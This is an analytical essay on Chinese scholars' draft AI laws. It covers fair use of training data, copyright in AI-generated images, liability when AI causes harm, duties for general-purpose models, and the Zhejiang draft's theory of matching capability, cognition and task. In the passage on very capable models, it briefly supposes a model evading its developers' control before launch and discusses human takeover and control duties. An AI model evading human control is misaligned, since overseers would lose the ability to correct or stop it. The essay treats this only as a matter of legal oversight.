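Article 24 of the 2024 draft would let a company train AI on a newspaper's archive without permission or payment if the training has a different purpose from the original work, does not interfere with the work's normal use, and does not unreasonably harm the owner's interests. The introduction to the English translation describes this as allowing training "in most cases", but that depends on how courts apply the last two conditions. If readers stopped paying for the newspaper because a chatbot summarized it, the publisher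 would have a strong argument. The company would also have to mark the source of the data conspicuously, which is manageable for one archive but very difficult for billions of web pages.

The Academy's team later moved in the same direction, but apparently not as far. MLex's *China's AI law academic proposal highlights fair-use, safe harbor rules* (2025) describes an updated proposal that would clarify fair use for training open-source foundation models. A rule limited to such models would reward companies for releasing them openly, while the 2024 draft would treat all developers the same.

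In November 2023 the Beijing Internet Court decided what the law firm King & Wood Mallesons describes as China's first case on copyright in AI-generated content. A man had made a picture of a young woman with the image generator Stable Diffusion, and he sued a blogger who had used the picture without permission. The court held that his choice of prompts and settings made the picture an original work and him its author, and it ordered the blogger to pay him 500 yuan.

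Article 36 of the 2024 draft would make the law on AI-generated content more certain, because one court's ruling does not bind other Chinese courts. It would allow such content to be protected according to how much the user contributed, provided that it met the usual conditions of copyright or patent law. Only a person or an organization could own the rights, which would belong to the user unless the user and the AI provider had agreed otherwise. The user would also have to disclose that AI had generated most of the content. The article does not set how much a user must contribute, so a court would still have to decide whether a single short prompt was enough.

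### Who pays when AI causes harm

Suppose a second firm builds a health app on the Shanghai company's model, and the app gives a user the wrong dose of a medicine. The user is injured and sues.

Article 66 of the model law would let her claim from either company if that company had failed to meet its duties, unless the company could prove it was not at fault. This helps injured people, who rarely know what went wrong inside a model. But version 1.0 does not cover how the two companies should share the cost, or what happens when the user was partly to blame.

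The 2024 draft has seven articles on these questions. In ordinary cases, a provider pays for harm if it failed to meet its obligations. For critical AI, Article 85 presumes that the provider was at fault unless it proves otherwise. The health app would probably count as critical because it affects people's lives, so the second firm would have to prove that it was not at fault. Wang and colleagues write that the presumption applies to developers, but Article 85 mentions only providers. Users pay for harm they cause through their own fault, and a developer or provider that neglected its duties shares the liability. If a company knew of a serious safety risk and did nothing, an injured person could ask for punitive damages in serious cases. She could also claim directly from the company's insurer.

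The injured woman's claim against the company that made the model is less certain. Article 90 makes the supplier of a foundation model jointly liable only if it knew, or should have known, that others were using the model illegally and failed to act. An honest mistake in a health app would not normally meet that test. But the Shanghai company's model may itself be critical AI, and she could then argue that Article 85 presumes the company to be at fault as well. The draft has no rule on which article takes priority, though in a case like this that could determine who pays most of the damages.

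Article 87 covers harm that a user causes on purpose, for example by generating pictures of someone else's cartoon character. The rights holder notifies the AI service, which must pass the notice on and take measures such as blocking prompts or closing the account. A service that acts too slowly shares liability for the additional damage. Chinese law already treats online platforms in much the same way. The rule works less well for generative AI, because removing one picture does not stop the model from producing a nearly identical one.

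### Very capable models

Both drafts have special rules for general-purpose models, though neither was written mainly with catastrophic risk in mind. Article 43 of the model law applies to foundation models whether or not they are on the negative list. Developers must manage risks to national security and the public interest, set rules for firms that build on their models, and stop serving firms that seriously break the law. They must also set up an independent body, mostly of outsiders, to supervise development, and publish a social responsibility report every year.

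In the Chinese text, Article 71 defines developers as those who *only* carry out research and development. Under a literal reading, the Shanghai company would stop being a developer once it sold access to its model, and Article 43 would no longer apply to it. The drafters are very unlikely to have intended this, since most companies that build such models also sell them.

Zhou Hui identified a more basic difficulty in a 2024 article on the safety of foundation models. The companies behind the models are essential to finding and reducing risks, Zhou argued, but they lack computing power for testing, work from abstract ethical rules and tend to favour their own interests. Article 43 partly addresses the last problem with its independent body, but it does not give that body access to the model or the power to stop a release.

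The model law deals fairly directly with loss of control, meaning that people can no longer direct or stop an AI system. Article 4 requires that humans can always supervise and control AI, and Article 50 adds a duty to allow human takeover of listed products. The permit system could matter more than either article because Article 24 covers research as well as sale. The Office could therefore refuse to let a company train a dangerous model, provided that the Office had put such models on the list. The 2024 draft does not include a comparable power.

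The draft instead has a more specific duty in Article 77, which requires developers of general-purpose AI to make it safe and trustworthy through "value alignment" (matching a system's aims and behaviour to human values) and other technical means. They must regularly assess its safety in light of its risks and capabilities, and report the results to regulators. Article 94 defines general-purpose AI as AI with broad cognitive abilities that people can apply in several fields. This would cover ordinary chatbots as well as the far more capable systems that the Chinese term (通用人工智能) can also refer to, so developers could not avoid the duty by arguing about what counts as human-level AI. But the draft does not specify which results would be unacceptable or what a regulator should do about them. Article 56 allows a company to interrupt the operation of critical AI in an emergency, but does not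 require it to.

Article 95 weakens these provisions by excluding scientific research on AI and free, open-source AI from the 2024 draft. If the Shanghai company treated training and internal testing as research, the alignment duty might not apply until the company was ready to launch the model, although the model could evade its developers' control before then. If the company released the model openly and free of charge, neither Article 77 nor the critical AI rules would apply, however capable the model was.

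That exemption addressed Chen's worry about researchers who cannot afford to comply, but it does not distinguish a student's small project from a leading company's best model. Carnegie Endowment (2025) describes the government's AI Safety Governance Framework 2.0, published in September 2025, as the first authoritative Chinese discussion of the risks of open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. The framework also covers catastrophic risks in more depth than the previous version. Lawmakers who wanted to use the 2024 draft today would probably have to narrow its open-source exemption, for instance by applying the law to the largest models.

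## The Zhejiang University draft of 2026

Zhejiang University's law school and three research institutes launched a third scholars' draft in Hangzhou on 24 September 2026. The two earlier drafts apply their strictest duties to certain types of AI, using the negative list and the critical AI category. Under the Zhejiang draft, duties depend more on whether a system is good enough for the particular job people give it.

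The team took about half a year to produce version 1.0. Over five rounds of revision, it cut the draft from 174 articles to 99, in eight chapters, according to *浙大版人工智能法专家建议稿发布* (2026), a Red Star News interview with Sun Xiaoxia. Sun directs the university's Institute of Digital Rule of Law and presented the draft's main theory at the launch. The researchers visited more than 20 companies, including Hangzhou AI developers and large internet firms, and discussed the text with ministries and outside experts. The interview does not mention similar visits to hospitals, trade unions or consumer groups, which would have been useful for a draft that depends so much on how people use AI.

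### Risk as a mismatch

Sun's central claim is that AI's danger comes from a mismatch between a system's capability, cognition and task, rather than from the machine's power. His principle of capability–cognition–task fit (能—智—事适配) would require the three to match. Capability is what a system can carry out, and cognition is roughly how far people can trust its judgement. The usual Chinese word for intelligence, 智能, combines the characters for cognition (智) and capability (能).

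In the June essay *中國人工智能立法*, Sun (2026) explains why he separates them. He cites the philosopher John Searle's Chinese room, a thought experiment in which someone answers questions in Chinese by following rules for arranging the characters, without understanding any of them. Sun concludes that people should not take fluent behaviour as evidence of understanding. His legal proposal does not depend on Searle being right, because a hospital needs to know how often a system makes mistakes and whether it detects them, and can test both without deciding whether software understands anything.

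The essay describes two kinds of mismatch. A system may be able to do more than its judgement justifies, or it may explain things well but fail at complex work. Sun considers the first more dangerous because the system turns poor judgement into action. He also thinks people overestimate a system's cognition as its behaviour becomes more human, which matters most in places like hospitals and courts.

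The theory works well for accidents but less well for deliberate misuse. An AI agent that reliably finds weaknesses in software may suit a criminal's purpose perfectly, and greater power would make it more dangerous. Sun's capability scale also includes several measures of power, such as access to tools, so his claim about power is stronger than his method requires.

His argument against anxious regulators is weaker. He thinks they commit a conjunction fallacy by assuming that bias, unemployment, privacy leaks and superintelligence will all arrive together, when several risks are less likely to occur at once than any one of them alone. He is right about the probability, but regulators have to prepare for each risk separately, and the chance that at least one will occur is no lower than the chance of the most likely one.

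### The three scales

The draft divides capability and cognitive maturity into four levels each, and task impact into three.

| Scale | Levels, from lowest to highest | Criteria |
|---|---|---|
| Capability (能) | Assisted processing; limited automation; high automation; autonomous execution | How autonomous the system is; how far its decisions reach; which tools it may use; whether it can run continuously; whether it can change digital or physical surroundings |
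| Cognitive maturity (智) | Basic; general; relatively high; highly controlled | Accuracy and consistency; whether its confidence matches its accuracy; robustness; ability to recognize abnormal inputs and correct errors; explainability of key outputs; cybersecurity; conditions for human takeover; control over the limits of its behaviour; traceability |
| Task impact (事) | Low; general; high | Importance of the rights and interests affected; likelihood and severity of harm; number of people, reach and duration; whether the effects are reversible; vulnerability of those affected; whether they can obtain a remedy |

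Assessors would judge a system's cognitive maturity for its intended use, so the same model could be at one level for translating menus and another for translating medical records.

### From the scales to legal duties

Sun wants the principle to govern eight parts of the law: classification, the allocation of duties, fit assessments, the identification of high-impact tasks, the intensity of supervision, risk controls, liability and adjustment over time. The main new procedure is the fit assessment, which covers a specific version of a system for a specific use and environment. Any change to the system or the task requires a new assessment.

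The draft presumes that a task is high-impact if it involves any of the following:

- life and health, personal freedom or dignity
- equal opportunity, education, employment or social security
- major property interests
- the courts, administrative enforcement or public safety
- a possible significant effect on a large number of people

The draft prohibits anyone from developing, deploying or using AI for certain purposes, whatever the level of impact. This lets it address harmful purposes that a test of fit would miss.

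For other systems, Sun describes a sequence in which regulators classify each system, grade it and then apply the controls for that grade. They would consider its use, intelligence, scale of deployment, autonomy and data sensitivity when classifying it, and grade it by the greatest harm it could cause. Grading by greatest harm is hard to combine with the theory of fit, because better judgement makes a serious error less likely without necessarily making the worst case less serious. Regulators would need to know whether a more reliable system could receive a lower grade, or only permission to do more within the same grade.

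The controls would apply during research, testing, deployment, operation, updating and retirement. Sun compares a single check before launch to an entrance exam, which is not enough for systems that drift or take in bad data. A system might move from low to medium risk when a new version is more capable, or from medium to high risk when more people use it.

### Medical imaging as an example

Sun illustrates the principle with software that analyses medical scans. The software can process many images quickly, but its reasoning about difficult illnesses is limited, so a hospital that leaves those cases entirely to it creates a mismatch. Sun does not assign levels to this example, so the levels in the next table, for one system that reads chest scans, are illustrations.

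| Use | Capability | Cognitive maturity | Task impact | Likely result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Marks possible tumours for a doctor to check | Assisted processing | Relatively high | High | Good match |
| Reports on routine scans without a doctor | High automation | Relatively high | High | Uncertain |
| Diagnoses rare diseases without a doctor | High automation | Basic | High | Mismatch |
| Sorts old scans by body part for an archive | Limited automation | General | Low | Good match |

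A fixed category for medical diagnosis would group the first three uses together, although a doctor checks the result in only one of them. It could also fail to reflect a change after approval, such as the hospital buying a new scanner whose images cause the software to make errors. Sun makes the same point with a system that performs a task affecting people's safety and can operate continuously, but cannot reliably recognize abnormal situations. A regulator could not tell from the system's category whether it was ready for that task.

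The fit approach also gives a hospital more choices when software performs badly. Sun would rather move a weak system to simpler work than scrap it, as in the last row of the table.

The example also shows a gap in the scales. Sun says people should assign tasks to AI by difficulty, but the task scale measures only impact. Reading a routine scan and diagnosing a rare disease are both high-impact tasks because either can affect whether a patient lives. Their difference in difficulty appears only in the cognitive maturity score, and only if the assessor tests the two kinds of case separately. A single accuracy figure for "chest scans" could hide poor performance on rare diseases, because most test cases would be routine.

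Sun criticizes the EU AI Act for focusing on a system's field of use and effects on fundamental rights, and paying too little attention to its capability and cognition. He expects this to over-regulate immature systems and under-regulate highly autonomous ones. The criticism is only partly fair, since the Act requires high-risk systems to meet standards of accuracy, robustness and human oversight, which overlap with the draft's criteria for cognitive maturity. But those requirements apply once a system is classified as high-risk, whereas Sun wants capability and cognition to help determine the classification.

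His June essay also sorts AI by field. Courts and schools should put judgement before capability, while medical, driving and military uses must meet the required standard for both. Finance and public administration should put fairness and proper procedure before efficiency. Media and industry may put efficiency first, within limits on copyright, truthfulness and labour protection. Lawmakers might well prefer this list to the three scales because it is easier to write into a statute and a company can look up its field without paying for an assessment.

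### What the draft leaves unsettled

Sun told Red Star News that three points most need further work: how to test cognitive maturity, how large a gap counts as a mismatch, and how assessment results should connect with existing tort law.

Measuring cognitive maturity is probably the hardest. Sun admits in his essay that researchers struggle to decide when a system has reached the level he calls cognition. He suggests they measure reasoning, explanation, transfer of knowledge to new settings, and the ability to recognize and correct errors. A medical system would do well if it could explain its findings and still worked on patients from other hospitals.

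The draft's criteria are broader and mix the quality of a system's judgement with that of the controls around it. Cybersecurity, traceability and human takeover are valuable, but they do not make a diagnosis more accurate. If assessors averaged all the criteria, software with excellent record-keeping but poor judgement on rare diseases could get a respectable score. A minimum standard for each criterion would prevent this, but it would also keep out some systems that would be safe in practice.

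General-purpose agents create a further difficulty because an assessor can list what a hospital's scanning software will do, but users may give a general agent thousands of different instructions. Sun recognizes that AI can turn an existing task into a new one. With an agent, this could happen halfway through a job, long after anyone had assessed whether the agent suited the task. The law would have to limit which tasks the agent accepts or rely on the agent to detect tasks it cannot handle.

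The size of an acceptable gap is partly a political choice. Lawmakers or regulators would have to decide which of the three scales' 48 combinations (4 × 4 × 3) to allow. They cannot subtract one level from another, because "high automation" and "relatively high" maturity measure different things. The decision depends on how much error people will accept for a faster or cheaper service. For the second use in the table, the answer might reasonably differ between a city hospital with many radiologists and a rural clinic with none.

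Courts already have guidance on liability from a 24-article opinion on AI disputes that the Supreme People's Court issued on 7 September 2026. Sun Haoliang, a vice-president of the China Law Society's economic law association, analysed the opinion in Legal Daily. Under Article 3, courts apply ordinary fault liability unless a law provides for presumed fault or liability without fault. They consider how people used the AI, how autonomous and transparent it was, what risks it posed and whether anyone could have prevented the harm. Physical AI products such as driverless cars come under product liability, which depends on whether the product was defective.

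Several of these factors also appear in the Zhejiang scales, so a judge could treat a fit assessment as evidence. Suppose the hospital had assessed its software as suitable for routine scans, and the software then missed a tumour in one. The hospital would argue that it had taken care, and the patient that the assessment was wrong. If a favourable assessment always protected the hospital, patients would bear the consequences of its mistakes, but if a mismatch always proved fault, companies would have a reason not to record doubts about their own systems.

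The assessments would also cost money. Companies had complained of duplicated compliance work, too many procedures before launch and heavy burdens on small firms. Scholars told Caixin in October that the draft proposes solutions to all three while protecting users' rights. A fit assessment could help if it replaced some existing filings and safety assessments. If it came on top of these, a small firm that sold one product to hospitals, schools and banks might need three fit assessments for every major version.

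Wang Yi of the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences proposes a different organizing principle. In *可信任导向下人工智能立法的目的重构与规范展开* (2026), Wang argues that China should have a dedicated AI law whose main purpose is to build trust. Wang thinks this would reconcile efficiency, safety and innovation, which lawmakers otherwise trade off against one another. Trust is easier to explain to the public as a purpose, but regulators would have more to test under a standard of fit. The two approaches could coexist in one statute, since Wang also proposes grading AI and adapting rules to its use.

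### Hangzhou's draft AI regulation

While writing the national draft, the Zhejiang team also worked on research for two local regulations that Hangzhou's Development and Reform Commission drafted. One is on the AI industry, and the other is on making Hangzhou a "city of innovative vitality". Meiri Shangbao's *为“创新活力之城”立法* (2026) describes the second, which also covers talent and the wider economy. It returned to the city's standing committee on 27 October with plans for shared computing power and regular lists of places where companies could test new products, according to Hangzhou Daily's *一张“网”连算力 一盘“棋”布场景* (2026).

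Shenzhen and Shanghai passed the first local AI regulations in 2022, before large language models reached the general public. Shenzhen Municipal People's Congress' *Regulations for the Promotion of the Artificial Intelligence Industry in Shenzhen* and Shanghai Municipal People's Congress' *Regulations of Shanghai Municipality on Promoting the Development of the Artificial Intelligence* mainly aimed to build up the industry. Hangzhou's draft is part of a second wave in 2026, along with drafts in Jiangsu, Guangdong, Nanjing, Xiamen and elsewhere. These drafts keep that aim but add more detailed safety rules.

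The Hangzhou AI draft was open for comment until 27 August. Meiri Shangbao's *首次将“开源开放”设为独立章节* (2026) describes it as the first in China with a separate chapter on open source, covering communities, licences, foundations and compliance certification. The draft would also support robotics, one-person companies and the market for tokens, the units in which AI services measure and charge for text. The city could allow limited trials of new technology whose risks are uncertain.

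Liaowang reports several provisions that would protect the public more directly. Algorithm providers would have to assess fairness and explainability, and tell users about an algorithm's basic principles and limits. When AI helps to make a public decision, the whole process would have to be recorded, and the basic logic and main parameters would be public. The draft is also meant to stop employers from using AI as an excuse for malicious layoffs, and it calls for retraining and help finding new work. Sun has a similar concern. He expects AI to create new jobs in the long run but thinks unemployment could come first if people do not retrain.

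The supervision rules also resemble his theory. Dong Yulan, who heads the commission's AI development division, told Liaowang that the level of supervision should depend on the use, the system's level of intelligence and a prior risk assessment, and should change over time. But the Shenzhen and Shanghai regulations already graded AI by risk, so the commission may not have taken the idea from Sun's team.

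A city can try out assessments and public records, but it has much less power over the legal questions that developers care about most. Hangzhou's draft proposes a flexible approach that would modestly widen fair use of copyrighted training data. But a city cannot add exceptions to the Copyright Law, so a Hangzhou company that relied on this approach could still lose a copyright case.
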